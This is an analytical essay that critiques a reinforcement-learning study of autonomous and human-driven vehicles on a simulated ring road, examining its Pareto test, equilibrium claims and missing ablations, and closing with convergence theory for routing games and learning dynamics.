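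When half the vehicles are autonomous and the order is random, human-driven vehicles keep a headway of 1.5 seconds and autonomous vehicles average 1.125 seconds, since half of the autonomous vehicles follow a human-driven one. Completely separating the two types reduces the autonomous vehicles' headway to 1 second.

| AVs in traffic | Average headway when mixed | Average headway when separated | Speed gain for everyone |
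|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.42 s | 1.38 s | 3.4% |
| 50% | 1.31 s | 1.25 s | 5.0% |
| 75% | 1.17 s | 1.13 s | 4.2% |

The allowance is therefore about as large as the gain that complete separation could bring if both classes shared it equally. Partial separation would bring less. Traffic would pass the test even if both classes became 3 per cent slower or the learned policy made no difference.

A better way to deal with randomness would be to use the 10 evaluation runs per scenario to estimate how much average speeds vary by chance. A loss within that range would be no cause for concern. Chen and colleagues don't report such a comparison for the Pareto test.

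The test does show that the AVs did little harm, which matters because vehicles rewarded for speed might have weaved through traffic and slowed everyone down. Chen and colleagues also found a somewhat higher maximum flow for the road as a whole, so the test's allowance doesn't mean there was no benefit. But a higher maximum flow doesn't show that both classes were at least as fast in every scenario.

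Summaries of the work are more confident. *Shaping Automated Vehicle Behaviors in Mixed Autonomy Traffic*, an undated project description from the National Center for Sustainable Transportation, mentions preliminary results in which both AVs and HVs travel faster. A version of the study, *Emergence of Collective Rationality in Mixed Autonomous Driving Systems*, appeared in December 2025 at *Algorithmic Collective Action*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. According to its abstract, self-interested agents "consistently achieve" collective rationality across diverse scenarios, without system-level incentives or payments between agents. Neither this abstract nor the full paper's mentions the 4 per cent allowance.

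### From fewer lane changes to separate lanes

In the mechanism Chen and colleagues propose, the lane-change penalty makes AVs change lanes less often. A lane change disturbs both the lane a vehicle leaves and the one it enters, so this makes it easier for other vehicles to move. Meanwhile, the reward for speed encourages AVs to settle in the lanes they prefer and travel there in platoons, groups of AVs that follow each other closely. HVs respond by changing lanes more often in search of a better position. These lane changes affect the AVs in turn, and this feedback may or may not lead to an arrangement that benefits both classes.

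The evaluation runs agree with the first and last steps. AVs changed lanes less often than in the baseline, and HVs changed lanes more often. The decrease among AVs is expected, because the reward penalizes them for each change. The increase among HVs complicates the explanation, because if lane changes disturb traffic, the additional changes should cancel some of the benefit.

Screenshots from a scenario with 40 vehicles per mile of lane and 75 per cent AVs show the middle steps. After 100 seconds the classes are mixed. By 451 seconds the traffic meets the criteria for equilibrium, with AVs beginning to gather in the middle and left lanes and more HVs moving to the right lane. Larger platoons form by 600 seconds. At 1,200 seconds the classes mostly use separate lanes, though they share the middle one, where the AVs travel as a platoon. The vehicles therefore kept rearranging themselves for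 more than 12 minutes after the supposed equilibrium. This scenario also favours separation, since in the earlier three-lane example of the bargaining game, 75 per cent was the only AV share at which the two classes could use separate lanes without either losing speed.

It is less clear why rewarding AVs for their own speed would produce platoons. In a lane of the ring with 34 vehicles, half of them AVs and all at their minimum headways, an AV that moves from behind an HV to behind another AV needs a quarter of a second less headway. If no other AV ends up behind an HV as a result, the freed space lets all 34 vehicles go about 0.6 per cent faster, but only the AV that moved incurs the lane-change penalty. Most of the benefit of joining a platoon therefore goes to other vehicles. An AV may still gain more in the short run, for example by closing a gap or escaping a slow vehicle, but those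 incentives can exist without any difference in headways.

To measure how organised the traffic became, Chen and colleagues combined two quantities. The first is the share of AVs that benefit from platooning:

B = (AVs in platoons − number of platoons) / all AVs

An AV counts as following in a platoon if the gap ahead is at most the distance it covers in one second plus 1 metre, which is 16 metres at 15 metres per second. The formula subtracts one vehicle per platoon because the leader gains nothing from the vehicles behind it. For example, if five of ten AVs form one platoon, three form another and two drive alone, B is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. If all ten formed a single platoon, B would be 0.9.

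The second quantity is the Hellinger distance, a statistical measure of how much two distributions differ. Chen and colleagues divided each lane into ten sections, which gives 30 cells, and calculated the share of all AVs (p) and the share of all HVs (q) in each cell. The distance is

H = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√p − √q)² )

with the sum running over all the cells. It is 0 if both classes are spread over the road in the same proportions and 1 if they never share a cell. A simpler version with one cell per lane shows the scale. If half the AVs are in the left lane and half in the middle, while half the HVs are in the middle and half in the right lane, H is about 0.71.

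With 30 cells, the distance is well above 0 even for randomly placed vehicles. At the lowest density and AV share there are only about 12 AVs, so most cells contain none. Chen and colleagues rightly look at the change from the baseline rather than the level. Their combined score, 0.5B + H, generally rose above the baseline and kept increasing over time. Because they report the change in the combined score, readers can't tell how much of the increase came from platoons rather than separation.

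The exception was the scenario with 25 vehicles per mile of lane and 25 per cent AVs. Chen and colleagues explain that vehicles with plenty of space can do well without any organisation. This fits their earlier study of cars and trucks, in which a larger surplus made efficient outcomes more likely. The scenario still passes the Pareto test with the 4 per cent allowance. A scenario can therefore pass without the proposed mechanism, so the passes in the other scenarios aren't evidence that the mechanism caused them.

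### Was self-interest enough?

Chen and colleagues conclude that self-interested AVs can produce these benefits without a system-level objective. To support that claim, they would need ablations, which repeat an experiment with one component removed or changed to see what it contributes. They report none for the reward, the network, the headways, the top speeds or the HVs' rules.

The AV's reward combines its speed with a penalty for changing lanes. Chen and colleagues justify the penalty by the effect of lane changes on surrounding traffic, which makes it a rule of thumb for external cost. *Tactical Decision Making for Emergency Vehicles Based on A Combinational Learning Method* (2020) similarly penalises an emergency vehicle for changing lanes when it is already at top speed, partly because it can't gain speed that way and partly to avoid disturbing normal traffic. Such a penalty can also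 serve the vehicle itself, since passengers may dislike frequent lane changes. Chen and colleagues' result may depend on their penalty.

*Cooperative Lane Changing via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2019) suggests that penalising lane changes could improve traffic. The experiment simulated a three-lane motorway where an accident held up traffic, and subtracted a fixed amount α, the "cooperation coefficient", from the reward for each lane change. With α = 0, labelled non-cooperative, stop-and-go waves travelled backwards along the road. With α = 8, these waves largely disappeared, and late in the run vehicles were moving at more than 15 metres per second, while the bottleneck persisted in the non-cooperative case. The reward in both cases also included overall traffic flow, so even the non-cooperative vehicles weren't purely selfish.

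Wang and colleagues then tried 12 values of α, from 0 to 48, on a road without an accident and chose the one that gave the highest average speed. The best value was higher when more vehicles entered the road and when there were fewer lanes. Tuning a penalty this way optimises traffic as a whole, even though each agent's reward contains only its own speed and lane changes. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they chose their weights. Training with a penalty of zero, and with several other values, would show how much of the outcome comes from agents pursuing speed.

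An even simpler comparison, without learning, could have AVs follow SUMO's rules but change lanes only for a large gain in speed, or never. If traffic then looked much the same as with the learning agents, calmer driving would explain the benefit without self-interest or reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues assume that all AVs belong to one company and give them a single network trained on everyone's experience, so the AVs are not independent learners. They describe the training as decentralised because each AV acts on its own observations and earns its own reward. By contrast, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave each self-interested agent its own deep Q-network when they studied conflict over shared resources.

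When AVs share a network, any change in policy applies to all of them at once, so no AV can gain an advantage by learning to weave through traffic while the rest hold their lanes. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) shows how much sharing a network can matter. In its simulations, 900 agents on a grid each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours and received their own average payoff. The agents either all shared one network or were split into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. The payoffs were the same in both versions, but cooperation was so much lower with ten networks that Weng and Lee set the threshold for its collapse at 15 per cent cooperative actions, compared with 55 per cent for the single network.

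The effect may be different on a road, and sharing a network doesn't guarantee cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, cooperation among agents sharing a single network collapsed as they explored more. Still, the comparison shows that high cooperation among selfishly rewarded agents can depend on how they learn. The most direct test on the ring road would be to train a separate network for each AV. A test that needs less computation would fix the trained policy for all AVs but one and let that one continue learning. If it found a faster way to drive at the others' expense, the original traffic was not a Nash equilibrium.

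HVs have random top speeds between 17.5 and 25 metres per second, and AVs between 21 and 30, so the midpoint of the AV range is 20 per cent higher. Faster vehicles have a reason to get away from slower ones, so the two classes could separate even if AVs followed every vehicle at the same distance.

This is most plausible in light traffic. At the lowest density, each vehicle has an average of 64 metres of lane, while an HV driving at 21 metres per second needs only about 39. Shorter headways therefore offer little benefit, and fast vehicles lose speed mainly when they are stuck behind slow ones. At 40 vehicles per mile of lane, the density in the screenshots, the average space is still 40 metres, roughly enough for most vehicles to travel near their top speeds. Two further experiments could distinguish between the explanations. One would give all vehicles the same top speed, and the other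 would make AVs keep 1 second behind every vehicle. The bargaining game predicts no surplus in the second experiment, so any remaining benefit must have another cause.

HVs don't learn, but the rules they follow may sort traffic by speed. *Lane-Changing Model in SUMO* (Erdmann, 2014) lists the motives for changing lanes in the LC2013 model, in order of priority: following one's route, helping others follow theirs, maintaining the desired speed, and keeping right unless overtaking. The first two should rarely matter on a ring without exits. Keeping right depends strongly on a vehicle's desired speed, and Erdmann notes that this rule is biased towards German motorway traffic.

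In a mailing-list exchange with Sanghvi (2022), Erdmann wrote that the keep-right setting "definitely introduces a bias in lane usage" and explained how to turn it off. The setting is on by default, and the main text of the ring-road study mentions no change to it. If it was left on, both AVs and HVs would follow the rule in the baseline, but only HVs would follow it once the network chooses lanes for the AVs. One would expect that change alone to put AVs in the middle and left lanes and HVs on the right, as in the screenshots. Rerunning the simulation without the keep-right rule would show whether the separation depends on it.

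Chen and colleagues acknowledge two of these limits. Their HVs follow a rule-based model, which they suggest replacing with lane-changing behaviour learned from data on real drivers. They also recognise that AVs from different manufacturers would follow different policies, and propose studying several classes of AV. This would bring the simulation closer to a real conflict of interest, since one manufacturer's vehicles could gain at the expense of another's.

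Third, they plan to use federated learning, in which each AV trains a local copy of the network and sends only its parameters to a central aggregator. This would keep the AVs' driving data private. If the aggregator sends the combined network back to every AV, as is usual, the AVs would still share a single policy.

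## How closely does the simulated traffic match the predicted equilibrium?

Besides applying the Pareto test, Chen and colleagues compared the ring-road traffic with the bargaining game's predictions and concluded that the similarity was not a coincidence. The broad patterns agree, but the simulation and the game use the same car-following formula, so much of that agreement would appear whether or not the vehicles cooperated. The match is weaker for the game's distinctive predictions.

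### A benchmark fitted to the simulation

The game has many efficient equilibria, one for each way of splitting the surplus, so Chen and colleagues had to choose one to compare with the simulation. They gave each vehicle class a speed-density curve derived from the Intelligent Driver Model, using the simulation's parameters. They searched for the split factor λ whose predicted speeds came closest to the simulated ones across all combinations of HV and AV density. The best value was 0.6484, which gives HVs 65 per cent of the surplus and AVs 35 per cent.

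Chen and colleagues suggest that AVs settle for less because their passengers enjoy other benefits, such as free time and less stress. The simulated AVs have no passengers, and their reward depends only on speed and lane changes, so this can't be the reason.

Differences in headway offer a simpler explanation. To go 1 metre per second faster, an HV needs 1.5 metres more road, while an AV following another AV needs only 1 metre more. If both classes speed up equally, HVs therefore absorb 1.5f₁/(1.5f₁ + f₂) of the surplus, where f₁ and f₂ are the shares of HVs and AVs in traffic. That is 82 per cent when a quarter of vehicles are AVs, 60 per cent when half are, and 33 per cent when three quarters are. The fitted 65 per cent lies within this range, so it may mean only that the two classes drove at similar speeds, which requires no bargaining.

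The predicted speeds differed from the simulated ones by an average of 3.50 for HVs, 2.70 for AVs and 3.10 overall. Chen and colleagues give no unit, but it is probably miles per hour, which they used for the same measure in their study of Interstate 80. The errors in that study were 2.32 for HVs, 1.45 for AVs and 1.89 overall. If the missing unit were metres per second, the errors would be more than twice as large as if it were miles per hour.

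Even in miles per hour, the average errors are larger than the speed gains on the half-and-half road from the earlier example. Mixed traffic on that road moves at 15 metres per second, and a split factor of 0.65 makes HVs about 2.7 miles per hour faster than that and AVs about 2.2 miles per hour faster. A model in which neither group gains speed might therefore predict the simulated speeds just as well. Chen and colleagues could have checked this by calculating the one-pipe model's error on the same traffic, but they don't report it.

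### Where the match is close and where it isn't

Chen and colleagues plotted speed and flow as colours on maps with the density of each class on the axes, and placed the simulated maps beside the predicted ones. The maps look alike for each class's speed, each class's flow and total flow. This is weak evidence for cooperation, since speed falls as density rises in any plausible traffic model. The flow maps add little, because flow is speed multiplied by density and both versions use the same densities. When the density of a class rises from 5 to 25 vehicles per kilometre, its flow changes so much that a 10 per cent error in speed is hard to see.

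The speed difference between HVs and AVs is a harder test of the prediction than either speed map alone, because subtracting one map from the other removes much of the pattern they share. The simulated difference resembles the predicted one but varies more. Chen and colleagues explain that the random errors in the two speeds accumulate in the subtraction. This can indeed add variation. For example, two independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 miles per hour produce a difference with a standard deviation of about 4.2. But the comparison doesn't separate random errors, which shrink as researchers average over more runs, from a real mismatch, which would remain.

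The most relevant maps show how much speed and flow improve on mixed traffic, because collective rationality is supposed to produce that improvement. In both the simulation and the game, speed improves where there are many AVs. Chen and colleagues circle the regions that look similar and acknowledge differences elsewhere. At some densities, the simulated speed or flow fell below that of traffic without learning agents. The game rules out such losses of speed, since either class can fall back on the mixed speed. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to randomness in both sets of runs. A correlation across all cells of the maps would be more informative than circles, since it would also include the mismatches.

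The theory matches the simulation best on the maximum flow of the whole road. The table compares the simulated increases with the surplus calculated for the earlier example and with the increase that complete separation would bring at 20 metres per second. The last column uses the simulation's headways and assumes that a stationary vehicle takes up 7.5 metres.

| AVs in traffic | Simulated rise in maximum flow (vehicles per hour per lane) | Predicted surplus (share of road) | Rise from complete separation (vehicles per hour per lane) |
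|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90 | 3.6% | 54 |
| 50% | 130 | 5.1% | 82 |
| 75% | 98 | 4.1% | 73 |

All three columns rank the AV shares in the same order, with 50 per cent first and 25 per cent last. The fitting can't have produced this agreement, because the surplus doesn't depend on the split factor. But with only three shares, a random ranking would match one time in six.

The sizes of the increases match the prediction less closely. The simulated increases are 1.3 to 1.7 times what completely separating the two classes would bring, even though the classes still shared a lane at the end of the run that Chen and colleagues illustrate. Shorter headways therefore can't explain the whole increase. Calmer lane-changing may have contributed.

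Chance may also have contributed to the reported gains, because the measurements are coarse. Chen and colleagues measured flow on 250-metre sections over 8 seconds. If they averaged over the three lanes, one extra vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second and staying in the section for the full 8 seconds raises the measured flow by 96 vehicles per hour per lane. If the maximum is the highest single measurement, the reported gains amount to about one more vehicle in the busiest section.

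Chen and colleagues also compared the predicted surplus with the improvement in their score for spatial organisation, which combines platooning and separation. The correlation was 0.53, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 28 per cent of the variation. The surplus rises by 2.34 percentage points for each unit of the score, which can't exceed 1.5.

Total density may explain part of this relationship. Both quantities tend to be low in light traffic and high in dense traffic, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. A better comparison would include only traffic of similar density. On Interstate 80, Chen and colleagues found larger surpluses and more frequent cooperation in lighter traffic, the reverse of the pattern on the ring.

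### Steady traffic can still leave a driver something to gain

The game predicts a Nash equilibrium, but Chen and colleagues looked for 20 seconds of steady traffic in the simulation. They call this a relaxed criterion because vehicles continue to brake, accelerate and change lanes. But it measures whether traffic is steady, which is a different condition from a Nash equilibrium, not a looser version of it.

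A hypothetical ring road has two lanes, each 600 metres long. All vehicles keep a headway of 1.5 seconds, take up 7.5 metres when stationary, and never change lanes. Twenty happen to be in the left lane and 15 in the right. Each vehicle on the left has 30 metres of road and drives at 15 metres per second, while each on the right has 40 metres and drives at about 21.7 metres per second.

This traffic stays the same over time. Rescaled to an average of 1, speeds have a standard deviation of 0.18 and spacings 0.14, which meets Chen and colleagues' criterion of at most 0.2 and 0.35. But the traffic is not in a Nash equilibrium, because any driver on the left could move right and speed up from 15 to 20 metres per second. A Nash equilibrium has 18 vehicles in one lane and 17 in the other, so a driver who left the fuller lane would make the other lane the fuller one and gain nothing.

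If the penalty for changing lanes is large enough, staying in the slow lane could maximize an agent's reward even though changing lanes would increase its speed. A test for Nash equilibrium on the ring road should therefore report how much an agent could gain in both reward and speed if it alone changed its strategy.

Behavior can also keep changing in a Nash equilibrium. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, so their moves vary from round to round. Similarly, commuters who choose randomly between two equally fast routes could be in equilibrium even though traffic on each route varies from day to day.

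Zhou and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the ring-road study, are more careful about this distinction in their later experiment with language models. They call an agreement approximately Pareto-efficient if the two claims together use more than a set share of the road, and they say that they haven't established Nash equilibria.

### Tests that the theory could fail

**Retraining one agent.** The most direct test of a Nash equilibrium is to look for a profitable deviation. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on a software library for research on games, defines agent i's incentive to deviate as

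δᵢ(π) = uᵢ(best response to π₋ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)

where uᵢ is the agent's payoff, π is the set of all policies and π₋ᵢ is the policies of everyone else. A best response is the policy that pays the agent most while the others stay as they are. In the two-lane example, measured by speed, the incentive is at least 5 metres per second for every vehicle on the left. The sum over all agents, called NashConv, is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Exploitability, a closely related measure, is NashConv divided by the number of players in a two-player zero-sum game.

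Nobody can calculate an exact best response on a ring with 100 vehicles, but a program can learn an approximate one. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning is enough for this because the other policies become part of a stable environment once they stop changing.

On the ring road, this is the test suggested earlier, in which one AV keeps learning while the others' policy stays fixed. Researchers would run the original and retrained versions of that AV in the same traffic, with new random seeds, and compare their average reward and speed. Because the AVs have different top speeds, researchers should repeat the test with a slow AV and a fast one. Starting from a copy of the trained network makes training easier, as *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) found when testing programs for the board game Diplomacy.

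The test is better at disproving an equilibrium than at confirming one. The Diplomacy paper notes that a learned response is generally not the best possible, so its measured payoff is a lower bound on what the best response would earn. A large gain shows that the original traffic was not an equilibrium, but a gain near zero could mean either that the traffic was close to equilibrium or that training failed to find a profitable deviation.

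The method doesn't require special computing resources or a two-player game. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a deep Q-network learned to play three-player Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, against two frozen copies of an agent called Solly. The network's average reward dropped to about 0.25 units per round against more advanced versions of Solly, which indicates that further training made Solly harder to exploit.

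*Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion* (2021) measured drivers' incentive to deviate when a routing policy calculated for an infinite number of drivers was applied to finite numbers on Braess's network. With more than about 30 drivers, the policy was almost a Nash equilibrium. The average incentive to deviate was 0.05, compared with a travel cost of 3.75, or about 1.3 per cent. The same measurement on the ring road would be better evidence about equilibrium than steady traffic, however long it lasted.

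**Measuring the relative gap.** Traffic engineers have a quicker measure for route choice that requires no retraining. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Assignment*, define the relative gap for user equilibrium as

α = Σₑ cₑ(xₑ)xₑ / Σᵣₛ kᵣₛdᵣₛ − 1

The numerator is the total time that all drivers spend on the road, where xₑ is the flow on road e and cₑ(xₑ) is the time it takes to drive along it. The denominator is the total time they would spend if every trip took as long as the fastest available route currently takes, where dᵣₛ is the number of drivers going from origin r to destination s and kᵣₛ is the time on their fastest route. The gap is zero when every driver is on a fastest route. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) also uses the relative gap to measure distance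 from user equilibrium.

Traffic can have a small gap and still be inefficient. On Pigou's roads, the gap is zero at the inefficient equilibrium and 0.5 at the system optimum, where the average trip takes 45 minutes and the fastest takes 30.

The same idea could work for lanes, with the fastest lane in place of the fastest route. In the two-lane example, a lap takes 40 seconds on the left and 27.7 on the right, a gap of 25 per cent. With few vehicles, however, the measure exaggerates the incentive to switch, because it ignores how much a driver slows a lane by joining it. At the Nash equilibrium of 18 and 17 vehicles, the gap is still about 4 per cent. Retraining an agent avoids this error because the agent is slowed by the congestion it causes.

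Fitting one split factor to 12 scenarios gives the game an advantage, though it doesn't guarantee a good match. Chen and colleagues could estimate the factor from the scenarios with 25 and 75 per cent AVs, then use it to predict speeds in those with 50 per cent. They should compare these predictions with those of the one-pipe model, which needs no split factor. If the game's predictions aren't more accurate, adding cooperation hasn't improved them.

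In their study of Interstate 80, Chen and colleagues set aside 30 per cent of the cooperative snapshots for testing. They repeated the estimate ten times on different parts of the remainder, and it barely changed. But they took a snapshot every half second, and traffic changes little in that time. If they split the snapshots randomly, many test snapshots had near-duplicates in the data used for fitting. Testing on an entire scenario or a continuous stretch of time left out of the fitting avoids this.

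**Removing type sensitivity.** The game predicts no surplus if AVs follow every vehicle at the same distance. Researchers could vary the AVs' headway behind an HV while keeping it at 1 second behind another AV, and retrain the network for each value. They would also need to run the baseline again with each headway. On a dense road where half the vehicles are AVs, complete separation should have these effects:

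| AV headway behind an HV | Predicted speed gain from complete separation |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0% |
| 1.125 seconds | 2.5% |
| 1.25 seconds (as in the study) | 5% |
| 1.5 seconds | 10% |

A simulated gain that rose in roughly this way would be strong evidence for the proposed cause. If the gain stayed the same at every headway, the theory would be wrong about this traffic, even if everyone benefited. Testing several headways is also more informative than a single run without type sensitivity, where a small gain could be due to chance.

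With a positive surplus, mixed and separate traffic are both equilibria of the game, so one successful outcome doesn't show which equilibria the agents can reach. Chen and colleagues placed vehicles at random before each run. Further runs could start with AVs on the left and HVs on the right, and then with the sides reversed. If the classes stay separate from both of these starts but rarely separate from a random one, separation is stable but hard to reach. If AVs always end up on the left, something about the lanes favours that side, and SUMO's keep-right rule would be an obvious candidate.

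The starting point of training also matters, because in a game with several equilibria, a second network trained from scratch might learn different behaviour. The study describes one training run per scenario, followed by ten evaluation runs of the resulting network with new random seeds. These runs test whether that network can handle different traffic, but not whether retraining would produce the same behaviour.

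### Learned routes and computed equilibria

Route choice is easier to check because traffic engineers can often calculate the equilibrium without training any agents. Shou, Chen and colleagues (2022) used such a calculation to test their agents in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Markov Routing Games*. In a Markov routing game, a driver chooses the next road at each junction instead of choosing a whole route at the start. The driver observes the junction and the time, and the reward is minus the driver's own travel time.

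The benchmark is the dynamic user equilibrium, which extends user equilibrium to traffic that changes during the trip. In this equilibrium, no driver can arrive sooner by changing route, given how congested each road will be when the driver reaches it.

The agents were self-interested but did not learn independently. Those with the same destination shared one deep Q-network. To counter the moving-target problem, Shou and colleagues also gave the network the traffic flow on the road an agent had just entered.

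In the first network, 50 vehicles chose between two branches, one twice as long as the other. A conventional iterative method put 20 vehicles on the long branch and 30 on the short one, with an average travel time of 13.7 time units. The learning agents reached the same average. With 90 vehicles, queues grew long enough to block the roads behind them, and both methods gave an average of 26. On the Ortúzar-Willumsen network, a textbook example with 13 junctions, 20 vehicles averaged about 5.5 with either method. Learning took roughly seven to eight times as long as the conventional calculation.

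The agreement is better evidence than the ring-road comparison because nobody fitted the benchmark to the agents' behaviour. It holds under Shou and colleagues' stated assumptions that agents have perfect information and that a fixed formula determines how traffic moves. Average travel time is also an incomplete check, since different traffic patterns can have the same average. In the earlier ten-driver version of Pigou's roads, total delay is 76 minutes whether four or six drivers take the narrow road. Comparing the number of vehicles on each route, or calculating the relative gap, would detect the difference.

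Shou and colleagues also trained 120 agents in SUMO on a map of part of Manhattan, with about 2,100 other vehicles and an accident that blocked a road. The agents' average travel time fell from more than 900 seconds to about 570, and they learned to go around the accident. This experiment had no computed equilibrium to compare with, so it shows that the agents improved, but not that each agent could no longer do better by changing only its own route.

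Wang and colleagues worked at a larger scale by giving each agent control of all the drivers between one origin and one destination. Each agent sets the fraction of its drivers that takes each of up to six routes. In Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 24 junctions, 528 agents control 360,600 drivers. After 10 rounds of adjusting routes, the trained agents had a relative gap of 0.46 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent for Frank-Wolfe, a conventional algorithm. After 50 rounds, the agents' gap was as low as 0.17 per cent. Wang and colleagues note that the conventional algorithm can catch up with more rounds.

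For Sioux Falls and the larger Anaheim network, Wang and colleagues set the system optimum as the goal and measured the gap from it, so those gaps are not evidence about selfish drivers. The team tested user equilibrium only on the Ortúzar-Willumsen network, with 1,700 drivers and four origin-destination pairs.

Their reward also differs from a driver's travel time. Each agent i has a local gap αᵢ, calculated like the relative gap but only for its own drivers. In the first round the reward is minus that gap. In every later round it is the reduction since the round before:

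Rᵢ(t) = αᵢ(t − 1) − αᵢ(t)

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the negative of the final gap, because the intermediate terms cancel. Wang and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.75, which makes closing the gap early more valuable than closing it late.

Suppose one agent controls all the drivers on Pigou's roads. If its reward is minus their average travel time, it does best at the system optimum, because it takes into account the delay its drivers cause each other. If it is instead rewarded for a small gap from user equilibrium, it does best by sending everyone along the narrow road, the selfish but inefficient equilibrium. A low gap then shows that the algorithm can calculate an equilibrium, but not that drivers who each minimise their own travel time would reach it. The gap also depends on the fastest route's travel time, which drivers on other routes don't directly experience.

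The comparison method in the same study is closer to the case of self-interested drivers, because it gave each of the 1,700 drivers a separate agent whose reward was minus that driver's own travel cost. With constant demand, these agents came within 0.16 per cent of user equilibrium, while the agents with the gap reward came within 0.02 per cent. Both figures are the lowest gap within 50 rounds, so they don't show whether the agents stayed that close. The two methods also differ in what an agent controls and how it chooses routes, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the reward.

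## Do independent learners settle at the equilibrium of a routing game?

The 1,700 single-driver agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment came close to user equilibrium, which we have mathematical reason to expect. Every congestion game has a potential function, a quantity that falls whenever a driver switches to a faster route, so selfish drivers reduce it towards a minimum. But agents that learn in large steps or know only the routes they have taken are not guaranteed to reach equilibrium. Some end up with worse traffic than at equilibrium, and others with better.

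### A quantity that every selfish switch reduces

In the ten-driver version of Pigou's roads, the narrow road takes as many minutes as it has users and the wide one always takes 10. To calculate the potential, imagine the drivers joining their roads one at a time, and add up the travel time that each of them finds on joining. With n drivers on the narrow road, this gives

Φ(n) = (1 + 2 + … + n) + 10(10 − n)

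With five drivers on each road, the potential Φ is 15 + 50 = 65. If one driver moves from the wide road to the narrow one, that driver's trip drops from 10 minutes to 6, and the potential also drops by 4, to 61. The two changes always match, because a move removes the last term from one road's sum and adds a new last term to the other's, and these terms are the driver's old and new travel times. But total delay rises from 75 to 76 minutes, because the driver saves 4 minutes while the five drivers already on the narrow road each lose one.

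Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that every congestion game has such a function. The number of ways to assign drivers to roads is finite, and each selfish switch lowers the potential, so drivers who switch one at a time must eventually stop. They stop at a Nash equilibrium, which in the example has nine or ten drivers on the narrow road and a Φ of 55. Michailidis and colleagues use Rosenthal's theorem to show that their networks have an equilibrium in which each commuter keeps to one route.

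Selfish switching therefore minimises the potential, which does not always minimise total delay. If the delay on each of two roads is proportional to its traffic, and each driver is a negligible part of that traffic, the potential is half the total delay, so the equilibrium is efficient, as in case A. In the ten-driver example, different splits of traffic minimise the potential and the total delay, and selfish drivers move steadily away from the optimum.

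### What the convergence theorems require

Learning agents all adjust after every trip, so Rosenthal's argument, which requires agents to switch one at a time, doesn't cover them. Later theorems cover them only under added conditions.

One of these theorems concerns regret. A commuter's regret is their average travel time over some period minus the average they would have had by taking the best single route every day. A no-regret algorithm brings regret down to zero in the long run, whatever the other drivers do. Avrim Blum, Eyal Even-Dar and Katrina Ligett proved in 2006 that if all drivers use such algorithms, the relative gap is small on most days, meaning that average travel time is close to that of the fastest routes available. The drivers may use different algorithms, but each driver must be a negligible share of the traffic. Convergence takes longer when regret shrinks slowly or when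 delay rises steeply with traffic.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extended the idea of a potential to games where the situation changes over time. In a Markov potential game, one function Φ tracks every agent's incentives:

Φₛ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φₛ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Vₛⁱ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vₛⁱ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

Here Vₛⁱ is agent i's expected return from state s. If one agent changes its policy from πᵢ′ to πᵢ while the others keep theirs, its return and the potential change by the same amount.

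Each agent learns by policy gradient, slightly shifting its probabilities of choosing each action in the direction that raises its own return, without estimating each action's value. When an agent adjusts its policy, its return changes at the same rate as Φ, so the agents' separate adjustments have the same effect as one program adjusting all the policies to increase Φ. Leonardos and colleagues proved that the agents reach a set of policies from which none can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. The number of updates needed grows in proportion to 1/ε² if agents know their gradients exactly and 1/ε⁶ if they estimate them from experience, so halving ε takes 4 or 64 times as many updates, respectively.

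The theorem guarantees only that the agents come close to an equilibrium at some point during training, not necessarily at the end. That equilibrium may not be the best one. In case B, which includes the two-route network with a priority road, the theorem allows every agent to end up on the worse route.

Convergence also depends on the step size. In an experiment with eight agents choosing among four places, the theorem required a step of about 0.00000001. Leonardos and colleagues used 0.0001, and all ten runs still reached the expected equilibrium. With 0.001, the agents no longer converged consistently. These agents preferred crowded places, up to a limit, so the experiment tests the algorithm but does not model traffic.

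A sequence of congestion games is not automatically a Markov potential game. Leonardos and colleagues constructed a two-state example in which each state has a potential, but one agent wants to be in the first state and the other in the second. Each agent can frustrate any fixed choice the other makes, so no equilibrium in fixed choices exists. This can't happen if the agents' actions don't affect the next state, as with commuters who make one independent choice each morning. The drivers in Shou and colleagues' experiments chose a road at every junction, so their actions did affect the next state, and the theorem would need a separate argument to cover them.

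### When everyone corrects at once

Large learning steps can cause trouble even on two roads with an efficient equilibrium. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies a continuum of drivers who all use multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm. Each day, every driver learns the delay on both roads and multiplies the probability of taking each road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's delay, where ε is a fixed learning rate. The driver then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

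If delay is proportional to traffic, the share x of drivers on the first road changes from one day to the next according to

x(next day) = x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b)))

where b is the share at equilibrium. The number a is proportional to the number of drivers and increases with the learning rate. When x is above b, the exponential is greater than 1 and the share falls.

Near the equilibrium, each day multiplies the remaining deviation by 1 − ab(1 − b). The deviation dies out if this factor lies between −1 and 1. Once a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to correct. For two identical roads, the limit is a = 8. Applying the formula to such roads, with 60 per cent of drivers on the first road on day 1, gives these shares:

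| Day | a = 6 | a = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 45% | 31% |
| 3 | 52% | 81% |
| 4 | 49% | 9% |
| 5 | 51% | 93% |
| 6 | 50% | 7% |

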